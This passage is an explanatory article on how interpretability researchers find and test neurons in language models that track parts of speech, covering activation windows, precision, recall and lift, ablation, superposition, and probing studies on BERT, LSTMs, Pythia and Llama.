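# Word-class neurons in language models: finding them from the text that precedes the next word

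## What a word-class neuron is and how its windows are read

A word-class neuron is a small unit inside a language model whose activity correlates with a part of speech. One may be active on verbs and inactive on most other words; another may become active at the point in a sentence where a noun is likely to come next. A language model is a program that continues a text by estimating which word comes next. It learns to do this from large amounts of text, without being given a list of nouns or a rule about where nouns go. The models still write grammatical sentences, so researchers in interpretability (the study of how trained networks work inside) look for where the models represent grammatical information. Single neurons are convenient to start with because each has one numerical value at each point in a text.

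The usual way to find out what a neuron responds to is to look at the text on which it was active. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes an early case from 2017. Kádár and colleagues took the 20 five-word stretches that activated each neuron most and worked out by hand what they had in common. Later researchers mostly kept this approach and added counts, control groups and interventions. The difficulty of defining a "noun neuron" precisely shows why these additions were needed.

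### From text to activation values

A model splits text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) has 12 layers, and Llama 3 8B (Meta, 2024) has 32. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens in each layer. An attention block collects information from the current and earlier positions, and then a feed-forward block works on each position separately. Each block adds its result to the vector at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

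The neurons sit in the feed-forward block. Leaving out constant terms, which GPT-2 has and Llama lacks, the block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} = \sum_{u} n_u\, w_{\text{out},u}, \qquad n_u = g(x\cdot w_{\text{in},u})$$

Here $x$ is the vector that arrives at one token, and $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ at that token. Each neuron has input weights, $w_{\text{in},u}$, and the product $x\cdot w_{\text{in},u}$ is large when $x$ matches them. The function $g$ passes large positive values through and shrinks negative ones toward zero. The block then adds up the output vectors, $w_{\text{out},u}$, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

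*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example in which a neuron multiplies incoming values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 by weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, then adds the products to get 0.666. If $g$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero and it contributes nothing.

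Newer models complicate this a little. Llama 3 has a gated block,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \left(xW^{U} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW^{G})\right)W^{D}$$

in which SiLU is a smoothed relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit now has a plain value from $W^U$, a gate value from $W^G$ and a product of the two, and a researcher has to choose which one to record. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, take the plain value, citing an earlier comparison in which it gave better results.

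Sajjad and colleagues use "neuron" more loosely, for any single dimension of any component, so each of the 768 numbers in the output of a layer of BERT, an older Google model, counts as one. One reason to use the stricter sense, a single hidden unit of a feed-forward block, is that $g$ acts on each hidden unit separately. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes the individual units more likely to mean something by themselves. This reason doesn't apply to the dimensions of a layer's output, because one could rotate the axes there without changing what the network computes.

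### Current-word and next-word neurons

Word classes are the parts of speech, such as noun, verb, adjective, adverb and determiner ("the", "a", "this"). A word's class depends on how it is used in a sentence. For example, "man" is a noun in "the man left" and a verb in "they man the pumps". A tagger is a program that labels each word with its class, using the surrounding words to decide such cases. Tag sets often make finer distinctions than school grammar. The British National Corpus, for instance, has separate tags for singular and plural nouns, which Saki Norouzi and colleagues merge into one label, "Noun".

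Models of this kind cannot work like a tagger, because attention at position $t$ covers only positions up to $t$. In the sentence "The old man the boats", a tagger that reads to the end can label "man" as a verb. At the token "man", the model has received only "The old man". A neuron that fires there as it does on nouns is not malfunctioning, because the verb tag depends on information that arrives two words later.

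"Noun neuron" can mean a neuron that fires at a noun or one that fires just before a noun. A window is the stretch of text that ends at the token where we measure the activation, and the target is the word that comes immediately after it. In "She opened the door", a current-word neuron for nouns fires at "door", the last word of the window "She opened the door". A next-word neuron for nouns fires at "the", when the window is "She opened the" and the target is "door". The model has not yet received "door" at that point, so the neuron's firing can reflect only what the earlier text makes likely.

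Both terms describe when a neuron fires, not what effect it has. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes neurons that always fire on the punctuation that ends a sentence. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that converts vectors into token scores shows which next tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. These neurons raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lowercase ones. They respond to the current token and affect the prediction of the next, and a determiner neuron could likewise fire on a determiner and raise the scores of nouns.

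### Collecting the windows

Suppose the target class is the noun. A researcher tags a corpus, finds every noun and collects the window of text before each one. The researcher also collects windows that precede words of other classes, and the result depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a search for a "politician" neuron. If all the comparison examples are names of people who are not politicians, the search may find a neuron for politics in general. If they are random tokens, it may find a neuron for people.

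Windows before nouns end in "the" or "my" far more often than other windows do, so a neuron that merely responds to "the" will separate the two groups well. The remedy is to match the windows, pairing each "I saw the" that precedes "dog" with an "I saw the" that precedes "old". Sentence position and type of text should also be matched, since recipes and court rulings differ in much besides their nouns.

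When a word spans several tokens, we need a rule for where to measure the neuron. For example, "Harvard" without a space before it becomes "Har" and "vard" in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied. For a next-word neuron, it makes sense to measure at the last token of the preceding word and use the class of the whole target word as the label. Positions inside a word are best left out, because the token after "Har" continues a word rather than starting a new one. A current-word neuron can be measured in more than one defensible way. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, average over all the tokens of a word. Gurnee and colleagues warn that averaging over longer spans, such as a French sentence, can make a neuron for French nouns look the same as a neuron for French in general. Another option is to measure only at the word's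 last token, which avoids averaging and uses a position where the model has received the whole word.

The choice that most affects a next-word study is whether the target is the next word in the corpus or the word the model predicts. After "She poured the", the corpus may have "hot" while the model's most probable word is "coffee". A neuron that fires when a noun is likely to come next would count as wrong here if the label is the corpus word, but right if it is the model's prediction. The prediction fits the idea of a next-word neuron better, but it makes the labels depend on the model under study, and using only the top word hides other words that were almost as probable.

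Saki Norouzi and colleagues look for positions where the actual next word and the predicted one belong to the same class. They had GPT-4o-mini, a different language model, write ten completions of each partial sentence from the British National Corpus, and kept the sentence only if all ten began with a word of the same class as the corpus word. This gives clean labels, but it removes the positions where a noun and an adjective were both plausible, which are where it would be difficult for a neuron to anticipate a noun. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) instead scores every neuron by its influence on the model's own most probable token, regardless of which word comes next in the text.

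### Ranking the neurons and reading their windows

The next step is to run the model on both piles and record every neuron's activation at the last token. Recording all the layers is useful. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia, an open family of models from EleutherAI, and found signs that the first quarter of the layers is the most entangled and that the middle layers contain neurons for context, such as the language of a text. Shilov and colleagues have since found that the neurons behind grammatical behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B cluster from layer 18 of 32 onward, a range that extends well past the middle. Model size seems to matter less. Across Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Gurnee and colleagues saw surprisingly little change in how sparsely the models represent part of speech.

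The simplest ranking is a subtraction. Antverg and Belinkov compute the mean activation for each class, $q(z)$, and add up the differences between classes:

$$r = \sum_{z,z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

With only two piles, this is the gap between a neuron's average activation before nouns and its average before everything else. The neurons with the largest gap rank highest. Activations vary much more in some layers than in others, and to correct for this, Sajjad and colleagues mention rescaling each neuron's activations by their mean and standard deviation before comparing neurons.

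The main alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. Gurnee and colleagues restrict theirs to a few neurons or a single one, so that the classifier identifies the neuron. Antverg and Belinkov found that one popular probe tended to memorise which word carries which label. This matters for word classes in particular, because determiners and pronouns are few and frequent, which makes them easy to memorise. A neuron that fires only on "the" could similarly be mistaken for a determiner neuron until someone tests it on "those".

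Attribution scores are a third route, and they start from the output. Shilov and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation $h$ by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top token $\hat{y}$:

$$a = \left| h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y}\mid x)}{\partial h} \right|$$

This estimates how much the neuron contributed to that prediction, but one still has to read the windows to find out what the neuron responds to.

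Reading a neuron means printing the windows on which it fired and looking for what they share. Printing only the strongest windows can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues give an example, neuron 111 of layer 1 (of 6) in the smallest Pythia model. On 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the same fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe", so a reader of that list would have taken it for a German neuron. On more ordinary text, it fires on a wide variety of word combinations. Some of the same team's "athlete" neurons also looked different once the team averaged activations for every token in the vocabulary. Most looked like neurons for a whole sport, and the hockey neuron looked like one for Canada.

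A careful reader samples windows where the neuron fired weakly as well as strongly, and adds some where a noun followed but the neuron did not fire. Some teams now have another language model read the windows and write the label. Either way, the label is a guess that needs to be tested quantitatively.

### Precision, recall and lift

Counting requires a decision about when a neuron fires. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), a method for summarising what activates a neuron, takes the common approach: an activation above a chosen threshold is a firing, and anything below it is not. One can then count in either direction. Starting from the target, take all the nouns and see how often the neuron fired just before them. Starting from the firings, take all of those and see how often a noun followed. Sajjad and colleagues draw the same line between methods, with "neuron search" for those that begin with a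 concept and "concept search" for those that begin with a neuron. The two counts have standard names:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{firings before a noun}}{\text{all positions before a noun}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{firings before a noun}}{\text{all firings}}$$

Two neurons from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model show how much a neuron's precision and recall can differ. Gurnee and colleagues searched for a passive-verb neuron and found one in layer 8 of 32 with high recall and low precision. It fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. They also searched for a general verb neuron and found one in layer 9 with high precision and low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, though someone who checked only recall for the first, or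 only precision for the second, would label it as if it did.

Some papers use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the neuron's firing as the ground truth and the label as the prediction, so its recall is precision in the formulas above.

Precision should also be compared with the class's base rate, which is its share of all words. If a quarter of all words were nouns, a neuron that fired at random would reach 25% precision for nouns. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, and a lift of 1 means that the firing carries no information about the next word's class.

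In an invented example, a text has 10,000 positions, 2,500 of which precede a noun. A neuron fires at 400 of the 10,000 positions, and 320 of those firings precede a noun. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 12.8% and its lift is 80/25, or 3.2. It looks like a fairly good next-word neuron for nouns, although it fires before only a small share of them. The next step is to sort the same positions by the last word of the window.

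| Last word of the window | Positions | Before a noun | Firings | Firings before a noun | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 360 | 290 | 81% | 1.15 |
| Any other word | 9,000 | 1,800 (20%) | 40 | 30 | 75% | 3.75 |
| All positions | 10,000 | 2,500 (25%) | 400 | 320 | 80% | 3.2 |

*Invented figures.*

Nine out of ten of the neuron's firings are on determiners. Nouns follow 70% of all determiners, and the share rises only to 81% for determiners on which the neuron fires. A neuron that fired on every determiner and nothing else would have a lift of 2.8, even if it were insensitive to what comes next. Most of this neuron's lift of 3.2 therefore comes from how often nouns follow determiners in English. If the neuron had fired at random within each group, 360 times on determiners and 40 times elsewhere, we would expect nouns to follow 252 and 8 of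 those firings, or 260 in total. Nouns actually followed 320, so the corrected lift is 1.23.

The precision of 80% means that a guess of "noun" when this neuron fires will be right four times out of five, but it does not show that the neuron anticipates nouns. The recall of 12.8% means that the neuron was silent before 2,180 of the 2,500 nouns, so it can be only a small part of whatever the model uses to prepare for nouns in general. The lift of 1.15 on determiners is small but not noise. Random firing would give 252 nouns, with a standard deviation of about 7, and 290 is more than five standard deviations above that. The neuron may simply fire more often on "my" than on "a", and "my" may be followed directly by a noun more often. Sorting by the exact determiner would settle that.

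The 40 remaining firings are the best evidence for a next-word neuron, because a noun follows 30 of them, against an expected 8. But 40 is a very small sample, and the lift of 3.75 will also shrink if most of these firings fall on adjectives, which nouns often follow anyway.

We can also compare the rival labels by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The invented neuron has an F1 of 0.22 as a detector of nouns to come and 0.51 as a detector of determiners just read (90% precision, 36% recall). "Current-word neuron for determiners" is a much better description, although neither is good.

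Oikarinen and colleagues give a reason to prefer such combined scores. They took neurons with a known correct label, deleted half of the positive examples at random to make the label too narrow, or doubled them to make it too broad, and checked whether each score went down. Precision alone cannot detect a label that is too broad. If a noun follows every firing, the label "a noun or a verb follows" also has 100% precision. Recall alone cannot detect a label that is too narrow, because a neuron that fires before every noun also has 100% recall for the label "the name of an animal follows". Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: F1, the overlap measure IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves.

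Plain accuracy failed both checks, and the invented neuron illustrates why. As a noun predictor it is right at 77.4% of positions, but a neuron that never fired would be right at 75%. The difference of means also failed, because it dropped for only about 60% of the neurons when the label became too narrow. Yet it is the ranking score from the previous step, and Antverg and Belinkov found that it was better than two probe-based rankings at picking out neurons the model uses. These findings are compatible if the ranking is used only to make a shortlist and a more reliable score is used to judge each neuron.

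### Testing thousands of neurons at once

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, with 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. If none of them had anything to do with nouns and a researcher tested each one at the 1% level, about 369 would still pass by chance, and the best of them would have windows that look convincing. In Llama 3 8B, which has 458,752 neurons, about 4,600 would pass the same test by chance.

One answer is to use a stricter threshold. Dividing 1% by the number of neurons in GPT-2 small gives a cut-off of roughly 0.00003%, which the invented neuron's surplus after determiners would still meet. However, such calculations assume that the positions are independent, and text is full of repeated phrases, so that thirty copies of the same legal notice amount to roughly one observation.

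Saki Norouzi and colleagues reduce the number of tests instead. They first shortlist the neurons that most often have high attribution scores for each class. Then they compare how often a neuron turns up for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, $O_i$, with what the class sizes alone would lead one to expect, $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

A neuron stays if its p-value is below 0.05. The test removes neurons that matter equally for everything, which is its main purpose. It protects only weakly against chance results, because the threshold is lenient and the shortlist and the counts come from the same sentences.

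Testing on fresh text is the better protection. Of 369 neurons that passed a 1% test by luck, about four would pass a second one on new text. Oikarinen and colleagues require separate data for discovery and evaluation, and Saki Norouzi and colleagues trained and tested their final classifier on a held-out half of their data. Shilov and colleagues used 10 million prompts to find groups of neurons and another 10 million to test them. Fresh text also gives a fairer estimate of the top neuron's precision, which usually falls a little on new windows because the neuron ranked first partly by luck. Fresh text cannot remove a confound, however, since determiners precede nouns there too.

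A random baseline shows how easily a test can be passed by chance. Shilov and colleagues found that their discovered groups passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. They also had to correct for popularity, because some neurons are influential on so many prompts that they appear alongside everything. The equivalent in a window study is a neuron that fires nearly everywhere, which has very high recall but a lift close to 1.

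### Switching neurons off

A neuron may pass all of these checks even if the model doesn't use it. Antverg and Belinkov stress the difference between information that one can read from a neuron and information that the model uses. In their experiments on two multilingual models, where "neuron" meant a dimension of the layer's output, the two overlapped but were not the same. The usual way to tell them apart is ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero or to its average, running the text again and checking whether the predictions change. If the model uses a noun neuron to predict nouns, ablating it should change the probability of nouns and leave other predictions mostly unchanged.

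Ablation also needs a control, because switching off any neurons changes the model's behavior. Saki Norouzi and colleagues repeat their ablation with the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer. The effect of an ablation also depends on the model's size. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single neuron that responds to French, the error on French text rose by 8% in a Pythia model with about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in a model with about 524,000. The neuron in the larger model may well do the same kind of work but share it with more neurons.

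When several neurons do the same job, the effect of any one of them can be hidden. Shilov and colleagues examined six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, spread over layers 2 to 14 of 32, which favour words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". To see how much the model depends on each of the six, they chose 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests and switched off nearly everything else in the feed-forward blocks of those six layers. They measured the change in the model's predictions as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons on and stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one of them off. Removing a well-chosen pair raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56.

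Removing these six neurons together, with the rest of the model intact, changed the probability of the model's top word by 0.42 on average, from a mean of 0.57, although ablating them one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. Not every group is this redundant. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So a large effect from a single ablation is good evidence that the model uses a neuron, but the lack of an effect is little evidence that it doesn't until the neuron's likely partners have been removed too.

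### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated things, but the procedure so far assumes that a neuron responds to only one. The Pythia neuron with its German fragments is an example. A polysemantic neuron may fire before nouns, inside web addresses and on the word "seven". It will have low precision in a window count, but so will a neuron that responds to a single category broader than "noun". Distinguishing the two requires reading the windows.

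The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. In superposition, a network that has more properties to represent than neurons spreads each property over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent many properties. This may not be the whole explanation. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. In one of them, the network keeps its properties separate, but along directions that do not line up with single neurons.

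If that is where the properties are, one can look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of a few items from a long list,

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction in the layer's activations and $f_i$ says how strongly that direction is present. Researchers call these directions features. The hope is that a feature responds to one property where a neuron responds to five. Shilov and colleagues point to a limitation, which is that the autoencoder learns to reproduce the activations and not the computation that the model performs with them. A feature can thus be easy to interpret and still play little part in the output.

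It is now less clear that features are a better unit than neurons, which many researchers treated as settled for some years. According to Shilov and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that on subject–verb agreement, sets of neurons can account for a model's behaviour as compactly and as faithfully as sets of autoencoder features. The choice of unit changes little about how windows are read. A feature also has one activation value at each token, so precision, recall and lift apply to it unchanged, and a feature that fires on "the" will look like a noun detector for the same reason that a neuron does.

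## Neurons ranked by the class of the word just read

In 2017, Kádár and colleagues started from a neuron and read the text that activated it. A year later, other researchers started from text with a word-class tag on every word. They trained a probe to recover the tags from a network's activations, then looked at which neurons had the largest weights in the probe. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2023 and concerns networks that are small and old by today's standards, but newer studies use similar methods, and the objections to those methods still apply. The label in all of these studies is the class of the word at which the researchers measured the activation, so this labeling can find only current-word neurons.

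### A probe with two penalties

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues studied a translation model and a language model. Both were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a summary of the text forward. A "neuron" here is one dimension of a layer's output. The part of the translation model that reads the source sentence has 2,000 neurons.

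The team ran 20,000 tagged sentences through the networks and recorded the vector $z_i$ at each word $i$. The probe has one weight for every pair of neuron and tag. It gives tag $l$ the probability

$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

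The first term falls as the probe gives the correct tags a higher probability. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero and leaves a short list of neurons. The third adds up their squares, which tends to spread the weight among neurons that carry the same information. For example, if two neurons are identical and their weights must total 1, the second term is the same whether one neuron has all the weight or each has half, but the third falls from 1 to 0.5 when the weight is split. The combination of the two penalties is called an elastic net.

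For each tag, the team sorted the neurons by the absolute value of their weight, so a large negative weight counts as much as a large positive one. They took neurons from the top of each list until these made up a small share of the tag's total weight, and merged the lists. Then they raised the share step by step. Neurons that entered the merged list earlier rank higher.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. First, they kept the trained probe unchanged and set all neurons outside a chosen group to zero. Second, they trained a new probe on the chosen group alone. The table gives the percentage accuracy on English part-of-speech tags.

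| Network and test | All neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, others set to zero | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| Translation model, new probe | 93.5 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Language model, others set to zero | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 72.4 | 24.7 |
| Language model, new probe | 92.9 | 85.8 | 62.4 | 89.4 | 79.2 |

The first test is lenient because the ranking comes from the probe's own weights, so removing the neurons with the largest weights will almost inevitably damage that probe the most. The second test is fairer, and the gap is much smaller. A new probe trained on the bottom 20% of the translation model's neurons reaches 87.2%, only four points below one trained on the top 20%. The low-ranked neurons therefore contain much of the same information, although the first probe made little use of them.

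A baseline that gives every word its most frequent tag, without using the network, gets 91.6% of English words right. The probe on all neurons beats this baseline by 1.9 points in the translation model and 1.3 in the language model, and none of the smaller groups in the table beats it. Neurons that encoded only the word's identity, and not how the sentence uses it, could produce scores like these.

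Some of the top neurons are still easy to interpret. Neuron 1902 has high positive values at third-person present-tense verbs, such as "Supports", and strongly negative values at past forms, such as "misappropriated". A researcher who looked only for high activations would miss the negative values at past forms. Another neuron responds to German articles. It would probably also look like a noun predictor in a window count, because nouns often follow articles.

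### The same method on BERT and its contemporaries

Two years later, *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to four larger networks: BERT, XLNet, ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. A neuron is again a dimension of a layer's output. BERT has 9,984 of them, counting the layer that turns tokens into vectors and the 12 layers above it. BERT reads a sentence in both directions, so its activation at "man" in "The old man the boats" can reflect the words that follow, which makes the task easier than it is for a model like GPT-2.

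The team chose the two penalties automatically, by trying many pairs and keeping the one with the highest score

$$S(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) = \alpha\,(A_t - A_b) - \beta\,(A_z - A_l)$$

Here $A_t$ is the probe's accuracy with only the top neurons left on, $A_b$ is its accuracy with only the bottom neurons left on, $A_z$ is its accuracy without penalties, and $A_l$ is its accuracy with them. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 0.5. With the top 20% of BERT's neurons left on, accuracy on 44 part-of-speech tags was 90.2%, compared with 28.5% for a random 20% and 16.9% for the bottom 20%. Part of this gap is by design, since the score is higher for penalties that widen the difference between $A_t$ and $A_b$.

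A new probe needs few neurons. Durrani and colleagues added neurons from the top of the list, 1% of the network at a time, until accuracy was within half a point of the accuracy with all neurons. In BERT, 400 neurons were enough, giving 95.9% accuracy compared with 96.0% for all neurons. With 250 neurons, accuracy was still 93.7%. ELMo needed 368 of its 3,072 neurons, so the number required depended little on the size of the network.

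They also checked for memorisation with a control task, an idea from Hewitt and Liang (2019). They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict these labels, which it can do well only by remembering which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. For BERT, selectivity rose from 14.5 points with all neurons to 31.7 with the best 400. By subtraction, the probe got about 82% of the random labels right with all neurons and about 64% with 400. The smaller set leaves less room for memorisation, but 64% is still high.

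BERT's word-class neurons came from every layer and were not mainly in the middle, while those of XLNet and the transformer version of ELMo came mainly from the lower layers.

### Few neurons for articles, many for nouns

Open word classes, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, readily accept new members, while closed classes, such as articles and conjunctions, hardly change. Dalvi and colleagues found that the probe generally used more neurons for open classes than for closed ones. For each tag, they counted how many of the top neurons it took to make up 25% of the probe's weight for that tag. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, whereas question adverbs such as "where" and German postpositions needed fewer than ten. Determiners and coordinating conjunctions also relied on few neurons. The names of the months, a closed set by meaning, needed only a couple.

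Durrani and colleagues saw a similar contrast in all four of their networks. The word "to" and interjections such as "oh" needed few neurons, and plural proper nouns needed more. They describe interjections as a closed class, although many grammars count them as open.

Vocabulary size probably explains these counts as much as grammar does. The tag for "to" covers a single word, so one neuron that recognises the word is enough to identify the tag. A handful of neurons can cover the English articles, which have only three forms ("a", "an" and "the"). There are tens of thousands of nouns, with no shared form or meaning, so a single neuron that responded to all of them and to nothing else would be surprising. A small count for a closed class, such as determiners, is therefore weak evidence that the network has a unit for the class itself. The evidence would be stronger if the neurons for common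 determiners also fired on rare ones that were absent from the probe's training data.

The counts also depend on the probe. A larger $\lambda_2$ spreads a tag's weight over more neurons that carry the same information, which raises the count even though the network is unchanged. Comparing classes within one probe is safer than treating "several dozen" as the number of noun neurons in the network.

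Antverg and Belinkov noticed a further problem. In practice, the step that merges the lists takes the same number of neurons for every tag. If one tag has ten important neurons and another has two, the first ten places go to five from each tag, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. This affects which neurons are in the "top 10%", but not the counts of Dalvi and colleagues, which come from each tag's own weights.

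### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Both studies judged a ranking by the accuracy of the same kind of probe that had produced it. Antverg and Belinkov objected that this accuracy depends both on how good the list of neurons is and on how well the classifier uses the neurons it receives. To separate the two, they tested every list with every classifier. They used Dalvi and colleagues' linear classifier and the Gaussian probe, which assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve. They ranked neurons with the methods that come with these two classifiers and with their own method, which uses differences of means. They used each ranking in normal and reverse order, and added a random one. The test covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT, where each layer's output has 768 dimensions.

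In almost half of the combinations, every normal ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one, as one would hope. In a large group of the others, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the linear probe with its own best ranking. Most of the part-of-speech cases were in this group, because the Gaussian probe is the one that tends to memorise words. From the accuracies alone, we would conclude that a ranking with the worst neurons first was better than the linear probe's ranking.

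The rankings still carry some information. With the classifier held fixed, a ranking usually did better in its normal order than in reverse, and a random order fell in between. But for small groups of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian method's ranking than with its own. The first few neurons in a ranking like that of Dalvi and colleagues may therefore not be the best few, which matters for anyone looking for single neurons.

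Their other objection was that the network may not use what a probe reads from it, so they also changed the top neurons at a word and checked which word the model then produced at that position. Setting neurons to zero had little effect. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 (of 12) could go without any change in the output, and 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. So they shifted the neurons toward another value of the property instead:

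$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\bigl(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\bigr)$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is the mean of neuron $j$ on words with the old value, for example present tense, and $q_j(z')$ is its mean on words with the new value. The factor $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. A shift succeeds if the word keeps its dictionary form and only the property changes, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept".

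Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 succeeded on 37% of words and changed the output on 49%, while setting the same 50 to zero succeeded on none and changed the output on 1%. For Spanish number in layer 12, the ranking by differences of means reached 40% with 80 neurons, compared with 23% with 150 for the linear probe's ranking and 16% with 140 for the Gaussian probe's. Ranking by differences of means is the simplest method and had usually come last in the probing test, but it was best here and in most of the other cases in multilingual BERT. On XLM-R, the other multilingual model, the linear probe's ranking did about as well as the ranking by differences of means.

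The shifts covered number, tense and gender but not word class. The test would be hard to extend to word class, since few words can change class and keep their dictionary form. The model also had the original word in its input, so the test concerns how it reproduces a word rather than how it predicts the next one.

Dalvi and colleagues also switched off the translation model's neurons in the order of the part-of-speech ranking, and the translations got worse. The translations got worse still when the team instead started with neurons that had close counterparts in separately trained copies of the model. The model evidently uses the part-of-speech neurons for something, but a drop in overall translation quality does not show that the loss of word-class information caused it.

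### One neuron or several

Gurnee and colleagues approached the question in 2023 by limiting the probe itself. A $k$-sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\theta\rVert_0 \le k$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ is the number of weights that are not zero. With $k=1$, the result is a single neuron and a threshold. These are neurons in the strict sense, hidden units of the feed-forward block.

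Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters has 16,384 of them, which makes about 730 billion possible groups of three. The team first discarded neurons whose average activation differed little between the two classes. For small $k$, they then used an algorithm guaranteed to find the best group among the remaining neurons. For larger $k$, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and trained again on those, repeating this from 256 neurons down to one. They trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each tag and scored it by F1 on text not used in training.

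Proving that a group of neurons is the best one partly answers the objection about rankings, because a poor score can no longer result from poor selection. A probe with a handful of weights also has little capacity to memorise a vocabulary, but it can still select a neuron that fires on one very frequent word.

The number of neurons a probe needed for part of speech hardly changed with model size, but larger models represented programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a network learns the most useful properties first, and that word class is useful enough that even the smallest model learned it. They also describe an opposing tendency, in which a larger model replaces one general neuron with several specialised ones. A probe for the general property then needs more neurons, even though the model represents the property in finer detail.

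These comparisons use each model's best layer, so they don't show how word-class information changes with depth. The two verb neurons in layers 8 and 9 of 32 are hand-picked examples and cannot establish a trend.

A poor score at $k=1$ and a good one at $k=10$ could be due to superposition, but there are at least two other explanations. The class may be a union of narrower ones. If one neuron fired on names, another on plurals and a third on abstract nouns, no single neuron would find all nouns, yet each would have a clear meaning. Or the class may be a combination, as "plural noun" would be if one neuron represented "plural" and another "noun". Gurnee and colleagues point out that one can recognise a union by checking which neurons fire together. Their neurons for different kinds of athlete fire one at a time, while neurons in superposition fire on the same example. This check doesn't distinguish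 combinations from superposition, because the neurons in a combination also fire together.

A high score at $k=1$ can also be misleading. In a search for neurons that detect the titles of scientific papers, one neuron had an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on such titles. The rest were on section titles, which barely lowered the score because they are rare among the random tokens that made up the comparison set. A second neuron may also carry the same signal. The probe needs only one of the two, so we have to remove the first and search again to find the other.

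Gurnee and colleagues proposed, but did not try, training the same probes on properties of the output, such as whether the next token is a verb. Saki Norouzi and colleagues later looked for neurons tied to the next word's class in Llama 3.

### Case and word class in a Persian model

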